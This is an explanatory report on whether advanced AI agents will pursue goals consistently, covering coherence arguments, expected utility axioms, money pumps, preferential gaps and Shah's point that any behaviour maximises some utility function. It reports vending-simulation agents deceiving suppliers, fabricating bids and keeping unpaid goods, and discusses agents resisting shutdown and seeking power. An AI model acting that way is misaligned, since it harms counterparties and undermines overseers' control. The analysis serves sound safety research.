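# Will advanced AI agents pursue goals consistently? Coherence arguments and the other reasons to expect it

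## The claim, its place in the case for existential risk, and the terms

A system is goal-directed, roughly, if it acts to make some outcomes more likely than others. A widely discussed argument that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction starts from the claim that advanced AI systems will be goal-directed. People who accept this claim give three kinds of reason for it. First, systems that pursue goals are worth more to the companies that build them. Second, training may produce goals even if no one intends it. Third, an agent whose preferences conflict will lose things it values, which gives the agent or its makers a reason to remove the conflict. Arguments from such losses are called coherence arguments. Much of the disagreement is about what kind of goal pursuit these reasons support and whether that kind is dangerous.

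Suppose a company tells an AI system to raise its revenue. The system might follow set routines, such as emailing every customer whose subscription has lapsed and marking down anything that has been in the warehouse for ninety days. It might instead plan as a good sales director would, studying competitors and opening new markets while staying within the limits of the job. Or it might seek revenue by any effective means, which could include deceiving customers, breaking laws where the fine is smaller than the gain, and stopping the staff from switching it off. Revenue goes up in all three cases, and people would ordinarily call it the system's goal in each. But a very capable system that would do anything for revenue might threaten everybody, whereas the set routines are harmless.

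AI developers already give systems instructions of this kind. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month and told it to generate profits. Claude came close to succeeding but failed in some odd ways. Andon Labs, the evaluation company that helped with the shop, also tests models on a simulated version of the task, *Vending-Bench 2*. An AI agent (a model that acts over many steps, using tools) starts with $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day, then finds suppliers, haggles with them by email and sets its prices. Its instructions are to maximise its bank balance over one simulated year, and they specify that only the final balance counts. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, led the table with an average of about $15,500 over five runs. That figure measures competence at making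 money, but doesn't show which of the three imagined systems GPT-6 Astra most resembles.

### The basic case

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gave the extinction argument a compact outline ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, wrote the outline in order to list the holes in it. It has three steps:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed.
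2. If they build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems seek will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
3. If most goal-directed superhuman systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because such systems would be able to take control of it from humans.

"Superhuman" here means somewhat more capable than the most capable human, so step one does not depend on anything godlike.

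Grace lists three reasons for step one. Goal-directed behaviour is likely to be valuable, for instance economically. Machine learning may tend to produce goal-directed systems even when developers are not trying to make them. Coherence arguments may imply that a somewhat goal-directed system will become more so over time. The first two reasons are meant to explain where a system's goals come from, while the third assumes that it already has goals of some kind.

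There are separate arguments for step two. Goals that are both useful and harmless look hard to find, because nobody can yet specify what humans want, and a slightly wrong goal may put the system in sharp conflict with people. It looks easy to find goals that are useful for a while and lethal later. In Grace's example, a system whose only objective is to maximise a company's revenue might profit the company for some time before it had enough influence to pursue that objective in ways that blatantly harm society. Even if developers find a good goal, they know of no procedure for giving a powerful system that goal and no other. As for step three, superhuman systems might destroy humanity quickly, through better technology and strategy, or gradually come to control the future as they accumulate more power and resources than people do.

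*Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a 2024 restatement from AI Impacts with Grace as its main author, is more careful. It explicitly assumes that people will at some point develop superhuman AI and that nobody will take special action to reduce the risk. Its first step is only that *at least some* superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed. This is much easier to defend than the claim about any given system, but it leaves a gap later in the argument. Step three still begins "if most superhuman AI systems have bad goals", and that condition does not follow from some systems having goals and those goals being bad. Anyone who prefers the weaker premise has to add either that goal-directed systems will be common or that a few of them would be enough.

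In the 2024 text, AI Impacts defines a goal-directed system as one that systematically chooses actions that increase the probability of some states of the world over others. AI Impacts intends this to be weaker than having a consistent utility function, so that the definition includes humans, who are inconsistent in well-documented ways but still tend to bring about certain outcomes.

### Utility, and why a maximiser would be dangerous

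A utility function assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An expected utility maximiser always picks the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the revenue system can either renew a contract worth $100,000 for certain, or let it go and bid for a contract worth $500,000 that it has a 30% chance of winning. If its utility is measured in dollars, the bid has an expected utility of 0.3 × 500,000 + 0.7 × 0 = 150,000. That is more than 100,000, so a system that maximises expected utility bids. If $500,000 is instead only three times as good to it as $100,000, the bid is worth 0.3 × 300,000 = 90,000, and the system renews. Each choice maximises expected utility under its own utility function. Under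 the theory, an agent can assign any utilities to outcomes, as long as the same fixed utilities account for all its choices.

Coherence, in the technical sense, means having preferences that satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes coherence arguments as attempts to show that an entity whose preferences break those axioms is liable to lose things it values. It is disputed whether these arguments succeed, and whether their success would mean that advanced agents maximise expected utility.

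Maximisers matter to the basic case because of instrumental convergence, the claim that most final goals (things an agent seeks for their own sake) give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and its own continued operation. An agent that wants the world to go a certain way has some use for anything that gives it influence over the world. Grace illustrates the resulting conflict with one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. The two goals are compatible, since everything could be a red cube, but if each project might fail for lack of energy, the two people are rivals for it.

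In step two, a goal that is somewhat off leads to an outcome as bad as extinction because a maximiser with almost any large goal has a use for what humans need. Grace notes two exceptions, utility functions that are easy to satisfy and those that give weight only to the near future. But many other goals become dangerous when maximised, even if their content sounds harmless.

A system inclined towards an outcome need not behave like this. It can tend to produce the outcome in many circumstances and still pass up many effective ways to produce it. Grace argues that an interest in everything that would help bring the outcome about comes from consistently applying one evaluation to everything, which utility maximisers do by definition but no law requires of physical systems.

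### From reflexes to an ideal maximiser

Grace calls systems that push towards particular goals without being utility maximisers "pseudo-agents". Strictly, every physical system with goals is a pseudo-agent, because finding the best of all possible actions takes more computation than any real system can perform. Grace describes a range of pseudo-agents, starting with a thermostat.

An ordinary thermostat turns the heating on below a set temperature and off above it. Suppose someone gives it a better rule for adjusting the heat, then control of the windows, and keeps extending it in this way. Its target stays the same, but it does more and more to reach it. Eventually it takes every well-priced opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, including upgrading the house, buying research and development, influencing the local culture, and building a mining empire.

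Grace imagines a robot that is far more useful than a thermostat but still belongs near the thermostat's end of the spectrum. It is a huge collection of IF-THEN rules that specify, for every situation, which direction each part of its body should move. If it is in the hallway, it moves north; if it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs, it raises them to its waist. With enough well-chosen rules, it could reliably tidy a house. But it doesn't search for ways to make houses tidy, so there is no reason to expect it to find a strange new way to tidy, or to cope in a house its designer never considered. Nothing pushes it to become more consistent either, unless some of its rules happen to make it revise its own rules.

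Grace calls systems in this part of the range "weak pseudo-agents". They greatly raise the chance of some objective while acting even less like maximisers than humans do. Horses may belong there too; AI Impacts gives them as an example of creatures that are somewhat agentic but plainly not zealous. In this report, a system is *weakly goal-directed* if it tends to make some outcome more likely over a limited range of situations without taking every effective opportunity to do so. It is *strongly goal-directed* if it comes close to a utility maximiser, seeking its outcomes by any effective means in both new and familiar situations.

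People fall somewhere between the two ends of this range. They invent new means all the time, but they also act from habit, keep promises that no longer benefit them, and choose between gambles in ways that fit no single utility function. Grace thinks humans may not be very far along the range, yet similar enough to maximisers to be alarming.

The sales director from the opening case belongs in the middle as well. In one of Grace's imagined futures, AI systems behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. They make strategic plans and forecast the market, but they do not build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because their designers did not make them to behave that way. If advanced AI looks like that, step one is true in the weak sense and step two is much less convincing.

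A system's position on this range is separate from its intelligence. A *tool AI* is a system that answers or advises while a person decides what to do and acts. It might analyse a company's market better than any human analyst and still leave the manager to choose a strategy and ask the next question. Grace argues that such a system can do almost the same intellectual work as a goal-directed one, and that the difference is that the goal-directed system also automates the high-level strategising.

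The task developers set for a trained system also doesn't reveal the system's position. Designers would have to write the tidying robot's rules, whereas modern systems get most of their behaviour from training. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a developer scores a system's attempts at a task, and the training procedure strengthens behaviour that earned a high score. Training a robot this way to tidy houses might produce a system that looks for ways to make rooms tidy, one that looks for ways to get high scores, or a very large bundle of reflexes. All three could behave the same way in the scored situations. Grace guessed in 2022 that training at the time produced something more like the reflexes, but added that the systems of that time were not the concern. Grace gave no measurements to support the guess, which predates the agents that now run simulated businesses for a year.

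### Three properties under one word

A single scale of goal-directedness from thermostat to maximiser is probably too simple, as Grace suspected. A tendency to make oneself more consistent, for example, may be quite different from evaluating options consistently in the first place. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defines "goal-directed" as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and even this short definition involves more than one property. "Consistently" concerns whether the agent's actions fit with one another, and "whatever" concerns the means. The definition also leaves open how far away in time and space the favoured outcomes may lie, which matters a good deal for existential risk.

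In this report, behaviour is *concerted* when its parts, across situations and over time, serve the same ends instead of undoing one another. Grace gives two examples of the opposite. Two people who want to go to different places and keep swapping the driver's seat will cover less distance in any direction than either would alone. A company that cycles through three chief executives spends one week expanding into textiles and the next cutting everything outside its central business. Behaviour can be more or less concerted, and it doesn't have to be clever. The tidying robot's behaviour can be highly concerted, with every rule helping to tidy the house and none undoing another's work, even though its means are fixed and its aim is limited to the house.

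A capable system can also fail to be concerted. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports a 141-hour test in the video game Minecraft, in which GPT-6 Astra got further than any earlier AI system. Partway through, an exploding monster destroyed the chest that held the model's best equipment and the bed where its character would reappear after dying. Vals AI, the company that recorded the test, says the model then spent several hours doing essentially nothing but farming potatoes. This is one run, and a player who has lost everything needs food, so the observers may have mistaken a slow recovery for a lapse. If they read it correctly, the agent had plenty of means available and did not use them for several hours.

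A system's means are more *open-ended* the wider the range of actions it will consider and take, including actions nobody showed it. If the two quarrelling drivers were good at finding shortcuts and talking their way past roadblocks, their means would be very open-ended, but their behaviour would still not be concerted and their aims would still stop at tonight's destination.

In a more worrying version of the vending simulation, described in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three new models each had a simulated year to make money, and all three deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 calculated fake price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*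 reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, had invented supplier bids, broken agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that called for refunds.

None of this behavior looks like a machine following set routines, but it is weaker evidence about the far end of the range. The suppliers were simulated, and the standard instructions tell the agent that it will be judged solely on its bank balance, which is close to telling it to be ruthless. The three newer models also did not collude with one another, so there were some limits on what they would do, whatever the cause.

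The same agents show that a goal can have open-ended means but a short *reach*, meaning how far the outcomes the system acts for extend in time and scale. Their task ends after one year, and profits not realised by then don't count. An agent that cared only about its balance at the end of that year would have no reason to build a business that pays off in year three. Grace gives the example of a player who cares most about winning the current timed chess game. However inventive the player is at the board, it would be a mistake to use the game's limited time to accumulate resources to invest in better chess-playing.

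Long reach can also occur alone. A forestry service might exist to supply timber a hundred years from now. Its means are closed, because staff may plant and fell trees only by the manual. Each new director reverses the previous one's choice of species, so decades of work largely cancel out.

The examples show that the three properties can easily occur separately, so evidence for one should not count as evidence for the other two without further argument. Making an agent more concerted, for instance, does not by itself give it a longer horizon. Discussions that start from an ideal maximiser with a large, distant goal tend to treat the properties as a package because such an agent has all three.

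Some writers, such as Richard Ngo, prefer not to start from utility. In a 2020 account of goals and agency, Ngo objected that practically any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function, so the description does little to predict what a powerful system will do. He looked instead at how a goal-directed system would have to think, and named six traits, each a matter of degree: self-awareness, planning, judging plans by their consequences, sensitivity to large-scale and long-term effects, coherence, and flexibility. By "coherence" Ngo meant that a system is unified behind the plan it judges best, which is close to being concerted and differs from the technical sense of satisfying axioms. Planning and flexibility bear on how open-ended the means are, and sensitivity to scale corresponds to reach.

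Self-awareness has no counterpart among the three properties, and the utility-based picture makes it easy to miss that a sophisticated system might lack it. A system trained on abstract, third-person data might build a highly sophisticated model of the world that does not include itself or its own outputs. It could answer very hard questions about an action's consequences without ever treating the action as one it might take.

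## Whether an agent that avoids needless losses must maximise expected utility

A *dominated strategy* is worse than some available alternative in at least one respect the agent cares about, and better in none. Paying for something you could have kept for free is the usual example. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who thinks the coherence argument fails, set it out roughly like this:

1. Unless an agent is representable as maximising expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
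2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximising expected utility.

The word "representable" limits the conclusion to the pattern of an agent's choices; the agent need not have any numbers in its head. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), probably the best-known exposition of the argument, gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as he can on a fixed budget. If he succeeds, he will take every option below a certain cost per life and reject every option above it, apart from options too big for the money he has left. An observer can describe him as pricing a life at, say, $500,000, even if Robert finds the idea taboo and just moves money around until he can't save any more lives.

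The argument seems to go back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who in 2007 tried to derive expected utility maximisation from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities. His example is a person who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and who will therefore waste a lot of time taking taxis from city to city.

Yudkowsky gives the example of Alice, who has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing. She gave four apples for each orange but then accepted only two or three apples for an orange. If she had kept to one exchange rate, she could not have made this loss. Yudkowsky thinks the lesson generalises to every departure from expected utility, including those that involve risk.

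### The four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences an expected utility maximiser can have. The preferences are over lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each (a sure thing is a lottery with one outcome). Write X ≽ Y for "the agent likes X at least as much as Y" and X ≻ Y for "the agent strictly prefers X to Y". The axioms are:

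- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X (or both, in which case the agent is indifferent).
- *Transitivity*: rankings carry over. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- *Independence*: mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't change which is better. If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z, for any Z and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1.
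- *Continuity*: nothing is so good or so bad that it swamps every probability. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that X ≽ Y exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high for X as for Y. So an agent that breaks even one axiom is not an expected utility maximiser.

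Independence is the axiom people most famously break. In Yudkowsky's version of the Allais paradox, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first. So no utility function fits both choices, however little the person values the extra $4 million.

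### Pumping money out of a cycle

Philosophers use *money pumps* to show how violating an axiom can lead to a loss. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that together leave it worse off by its own preferences. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a plum, and a plum to an apple, in each case by more than one cent. It starts with an apple. A trader offers it a plum for the apple and one cent, then a pear for the plum and one cent, and finally the original apple for the pear and one cent. The agent accepts each trade and ends up with the same apple and three cents less. If its preferences stay the same, the trader can repeat the cycle, and the agent would lose $300 over ten thousand rounds.

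Cyclic preferences can be less arbitrary than this. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who in those cases prefers less sugar. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

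Gustafsson points out a weakness in the simple pump. If the pump works only when the agent doesn't know what trades are coming, the loss may just show that the trader knew more than the agent. But if the agent knows all three offers in advance, it can reason backwards. At the last offer it would swap the pear for the apple, so accepting the second offer means ending up with the apple and three cents less. It prefers the plum to that, so it takes the plum, refuses the second trade, and is not pumped.

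Gustafsson's repair is to ask for the money first. The agent holds an apple and knows that up to three offers are coming, which stop as soon as it accepts one:

1. Pay one cent and keep the apple.
2. Swap the apple for a pear.
3. Swap the apple for a plum.

If the agent got to the plum offer, it would accept, since it prefers plums to apples. So when it is offered the pear, it is really choosing between a pear and a plum, and it would take the pear. At the start, then, it is really choosing between an apple minus one cent and a pear. It prefers the apple minus one cent, so it pays, even though it could have kept the apple for free by refusing all three offers. Foresight doesn't prevent this loss. Gustafsson shows that if the agent's preferences stay the same when prices change slightly, a longer series of offers can extract more than a million dollars in the same way.

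A pump like this works only on preferences about certain things. Someone who enjoyed the haggling itself would have lost nothing, and if preferences can be about anything, any behaviour maximises some utility function. But for preferences about fruit and money, the argument against cyclic preferences looks strong, because each step follows from what the agent prefers among the options it still has.

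Independence is harder to defend with money pumps. Yudkowsky's pump for the Allais preferences uses a switch with two settings, a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and it starts on the certain million. A coin flip will decide whether the agent gets nothing or gets whatever the switch is set to. Before the flip, the agent is comparing a 50% chance of $1 million with a 45% chance of $5 million, so it pays a penny to move the switch. If it wins the flip, the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so it pays another penny to move the switch back. But an agent that foresaw this would not pay the first penny. Gustafsson claims to have compelling money pumps for Independence, Completeness and Transitivity, but only something that is almost a money pump for Continuity. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay from March 2026, argues instead that agents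 can drop Independence without becoming exploitable, and that several established rivals to expected utility theory do drop it.

### What the theorems establish

Yudkowsky admits that his examples are not proofs, but presents them as illustrations of a large group of "coherence theorems". Thornley objects that there are no such theorems. He went through the theorems that people cite and found none stating that agents who can't be represented as expected utility maximisers are liable to pursue dominated strategies.

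The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that agents whose preferences satisfy the four axioms, and only those agents, maximise the expected value of some utility function. Leonard Savage's theorem has the same form, but it derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given. Neither theorem shows whether agents that violate its axioms suffer needless losses.

Dutch book arguments do involve losses. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a net loss. In Yudkowsky's example, someone gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. They are offered 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. They value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept, and they are certain to lose a fifth of an apple. This is a good reason to have probabilities that add up to one.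 But it constrains only beliefs, and an agent with coherent probabilities can still have preferences that break the axioms.

The best candidate is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky calls the real argument, though he admits he can't demonstrate it simply. Roughly, a policy for choosing actions based on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. That is close to what the coherence argument needs. However, as Thornley points out, the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent must have such preferences to avoid losses.

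Many people on the forums where Thornley published the objection thought it was a quibble about words. Yudkowsky uses "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result showing that an agent that doesn't defeat itself in some particular way must be consistent in some corresponding way, and such theorems do exist. One critic proved a small one: if an agent puts a price on every swap between possible worlds, and no loop of swaps extracts money from it, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that ruling out cycles is much less than the argument needs. The critic acknowledged that the proof assumed completeness by giving the agent a price for every swap.

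Other critics doubted that anyone had ever believed the strong claim. Yudkowsky concludes only that expected utility is the obvious interim guess about how a very capable machine would look to us, at least approximately and barring special cases. But in the same essay he asserts that not being viewable as an expected utility agent "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies". I think the critics are right that "there are no coherence theorems" is needlessly provocative, but Thornley is right about the premise.

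*Let's look for coherence theorems*, a response to Thornley's objection, tries to state the missing theorem precisely and then refutes it. The proposed theorem is that in a game played over many turns, any strategy that doesn't maximise expected utility is dominated. The counterexample is a game with a hidden whole number, in which the player can either refuse to play or name a number. The player loses by naming the hidden number and wins by naming any other. Winning is better than refusing, which is better than losing.

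Refusing is not dominated, because any number the player names could be the hidden one. But refusing doesn't maximise expected utility. Suppose winning is worth a more than refusing, and losing is worth b less. Naming the number n then has higher expected utility than refusing whenever the probability that n is the hidden number is below a/(a + b). Some number always has a low enough probability, because there are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities can't add up to more than one.

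The counterexample depends on an unlimited supply of numbers. The author notes that the complete class theorem covers games in which only the first move matters, and doesn't know what happens in games with a fixed maximum length. One commenter objected that a player who turns down every bet, however good the odds, is plainly doing something wrong, even if the strategy isn't dominated. That seems fair, but it is a problem for the coherence argument, which was supposed to derive probabilities from losses that anyone would recognise. The commenter's objection already assumes that there are odds.

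### Preferences with gaps

Thornley mainly disputes Completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. An agent can lack a preference in two ways, and indifference is only one of them. Completeness can still look trivial, because an agent that has to choose between two options will choose one, and an agent that chooses at random seems to be indifferent.

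An agent that cares only about money is indifferent between two pots holding equal amounts, and adding a dollar to either pot makes the agent prefer that one. An agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might also have no preference, but still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, a lack of preference that persists when one of the options gets slightly better or worse.

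No utility function can represent a gap in an agent's preferences. If "no preference" means equal utility, then the album has the same utility as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar. Those two must then have equal utility, which contradicts the agent's preference for the egg plus a dollar.

There is a money pump for gaps too, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. Call the egg A, the egg with a dollar less A-minus, and the album B. The agent prefers A to A-minus and has a gap between B and each of them. The decision tree has two steps:

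- At step one the agent can keep A, which ends the matter, or go on to step two.
- At step two the agent can take B or A-minus.

Since the agent doesn't prefer A to B, it might go on to step two. Since it doesn't prefer B to A-minus, it might then take A-minus, and so pay a dollar for an egg it already had.

A cyclic agent's preferences compel it to pay at every step, whereas the agent with a gap is free to take the album at step two. Thornley therefore proposes a policy: never choose an option that is strictly worse than one you have already turned down. Having turned down A, the agent won't take A-minus, so it ends up with the album. It doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so by its own standards it has lost nothing.

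Thornley also argues that the policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent turns down A and later has to choose between B and C. The policy could force it to act against its preferences only by forbidding the option it prefers, say B, because B is worse than A. But since the agent prefers B to C, transitivity makes C worse than A as well, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept A.

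Agents with cyclic preferences can't avoid losses as easily. The fruit trader's victim could keep its apple without paying anything by resolving to refuse all three of Gustafsson's offers, but at the last offer it would have to refuse a plum and keep the apple, even though it prefers the plum.

Doubts about Completeness may also weaken the case for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity, because Gustafsson's pumps for all three assume that preferences are complete. The pump against strict cycles doesn't need that assumption, but an agent can avoid strict cycles and still violate Transitivity. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires neither Completeness nor Transitivity. Bradley instead proposes Suzumura consistency, which forbids any loop of "at least as good as" that includes a strict preference. The preferences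 of an agent that meets this condition can be extended into a complete ranking, often in many different ways, but the agent need not have settled on one.

### Whether the past may count

Thornley's policy makes the agent's choice at step two depend on what it turned down at step one. Gustafsson's arguments rule this out by relying on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, which says that whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach. The agent can no longer get the egg at step two, so under this principle, having turned it down is no reason to refuse A-minus. Gustafsson defends the principle at length against "resolute" choosers, who make a plan and stick to it.

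Gustafsson may be right about which preferences are rational, but the coherence argument is a prediction about what machines will be like. A machine that sticks to its plans might be irrational in his sense and still lose no money. As Thornley replies, the prediction depends on whether such an agent is possible, and it clearly is.

However, real agents seldom know what offers are coming, and the policy has a drawback when they don't. A commenter on *Let's look for coherence theorems* imagines someone who turns down a first suitor, finds that all the later ones are worse, refuses them all on principle, and ends up single. If this person can't compare being single with any of the possible marriages, the result isn't dominated, but a very capable agent still seems unlikely to follow the policy without exceptions.

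### Whether an incomplete agent would fill in its gaps

A different reply grants that agents with gaps can avoid sure losses, but holds that they would do better without the gaps. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, make this case with two people who have to share a pizza. (Wentworth had argued the opposite four years earlier.) Their utilities are:

| Topping | John | David |
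|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Occasionally someone offers to replace John and David's pizza with a randomly chosen one, and they accept only if both prefer it. Considered as a single agent, the pair has a preferential gap between anchovy and mushroom and another between anchovy and pepperoni. John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can end up keeping mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni.

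Wentworth and Lorell's solution is a contract under which each man gives up his veto with a certain probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if John gave up his veto, 10 in every 100 evenings would end with anchovy instead of mushroom, and if David gave up his, 20 in 100 would end with pepperoni instead of anchovy. They agree that John will give up his veto for certain and David will toss a coin to decide whether to give up his. Ignoring knock-on effects, anchovy gains ten evenings and loses ten on average, so the contract replaces ten mushroom evenings with ten pepperoni evenings, a change both men welcome.

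Wentworth and Lorell argue that the trick works in general. If an agent prefers A to B but has no preference between C and either of them, it can fill in the missing preferences at random, with probabilities chosen so that it ends up with A more often and B less often. Agents with no such trio of options already act like utility maximisers. So an agent that can bind or modify itself has a reason to complete its preferences, and will keep doing so until it is a utility maximiser.

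They don't claim that this is rigorous. The oddest feature, which they point out, is that the two men take each trade without considering later ones but plan carefully when they sign the contract. This could describe a system that is tuned in advance, by its designer or by training, and then left to react, but not an agent that plans ahead throughout.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen studies agents of that second sort and claims that Wentworth and Lorell are wrong to think gaps lead to dominated strategies. Petersen's agents are Suzumura consistent and follow a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent considers the plans acceptable to it and picks any that was not strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. Like Thornley's policy, the rule only breaks ties, so the agent never has to choose something it likes less.

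Petersen proves that agents following this rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. The agent only needs to look ahead and follow whichever plan the rule now permits if there is no uncertainty, or if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. If the chance does depend on those plans, the agent has to combine the rule with backward reasoning. In the pizza example, these results suggest that an agent could accept anchovy as a step in a plan to get pepperoni, and so collect the gain without acquiring any new preference about anchovy.

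After enough choices, such an agent's earlier decisions might constrain it so tightly that it behaves just like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. He responds with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it was equally free to go to the water. Petersen also proves that when agents run into options they had never conceived of, some gaps in their preferences always remain, however many choices they face.

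A critic commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that this only moves the trammelling to the beginning, when the agent picks its plan. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. The critic has a point about what an observer will see, since a single course of action that follows an undominated plan may look just like that of an agent with a complete ranking. But the two agents would still differ in what they would have been willing to do.

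That difference matters in practice because Thornley hopes to train agents that have no preference between being shut down sooner or later, so that they won't give anything up to prevent an earlier shutdown. The proposal works only if the agents continue to lack that preference. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their argument, if correct, is bad news for the proposal.

### Whether advanced agents will avoid exploitation

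Thornley's objection doesn't address the other premise, which sounds obvious because a system that keeps paying for its own apple doesn't seem very advanced. Adam Bales, also a philosopher, questions this premise in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023). An agent can be exploitable without ever being exploited. For example, an agent running a vending business might have cyclic preferences about the colour of its machine, but it will never lose money because of them if nobody offers to repaint the machine.

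Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute, because there are too many possibilities to consider. He adds that a machine that goes in circles only in ways too subtle for humans to notice will still look coherent to us. This is plausible for contests in which the machine is far better than any human, but it means the machine may still be pursuing dominated strategies. An agent can also stop a loss without repairing the preferences that caused it. For example, an agent that has paid a trader three cents to get back its own apple can refuse to deal with that trader again. Money-pump theorems don't establish whether losses give an agent, or its makers, enough reason to repair its preferences, because that depends on their incentives.

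The argument against cycles still has some force. If a capable agent has cyclic preferences over things it cares about, regularly meets people willing to make the trades, and chooses only by comparing the options in front of it, it will lose a lot, and it would be surprising if this continued for long. This is a reason to expect advanced agents to avoid costly cycles in the areas where they operate, but it falls well short of showing that one utility function will account for everything they do.

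An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can still be dangerous. When Yudkowsky asked for a concrete case of a powerful agent that the complete class theorem doesn't cover, Thornley told him to imagine an agent as powerful as he liked, with one preferential gap between A and B and another between A-minus and B. Such an agent is not an expected utility maximiser, but it could be just as dangerous as one if its only gaps concern an egg and a wedding album.

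## Whether maximising expected utility makes an agent goal-directed

According to Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems*, people who make the coherence argument usually go on to suggest that agents that maximise expected utility will probably look goal-directed, seek power and resources, and resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, argued that this does not follow, even if advanced agents do maximise expected utility. Shah pointed out that every possible way of behaving maximises some utility function, including ways that nobody would call goal-directed.

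### A utility function for any behaviour

An agent's *policy* is a complete rule for what it does. For every history h, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far, the policy specifies an action a. Shah takes any policy at all and defines a utility function from it:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy collects 1 at every step, while any other agent collects 0 at least once and so ends up with less.

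One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. Suppose a random number generator makes it jerk either its left arm or its right arm each second. If the sequence begins left, right, right, U gives 1 to a left twitch in the first second and 1 to a right twitch in each of the next two. The robot scores 3 after three seconds, and any other sequence would have scored 2 or less. The robot therefore maximises U perfectly, although U is only a list of its twitches.

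A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper using this construction pointed out that it needs a small repair. Suppose the robot's right twitch in the third second will hit its own off switch, so that it finishes with 3 points. If it twitched left instead, it would lose one point but could continue its sequence for another hundred seconds and finish with 102. Under U, twitching left would therefore have been better. The repair gives the robot no more points from its first departure from the policy onward. Twitching left then leaves it with 2, so its actual behaviour is best again. Shah accepted the point and explained that he had been assuming a process that never ends, for which either version works.

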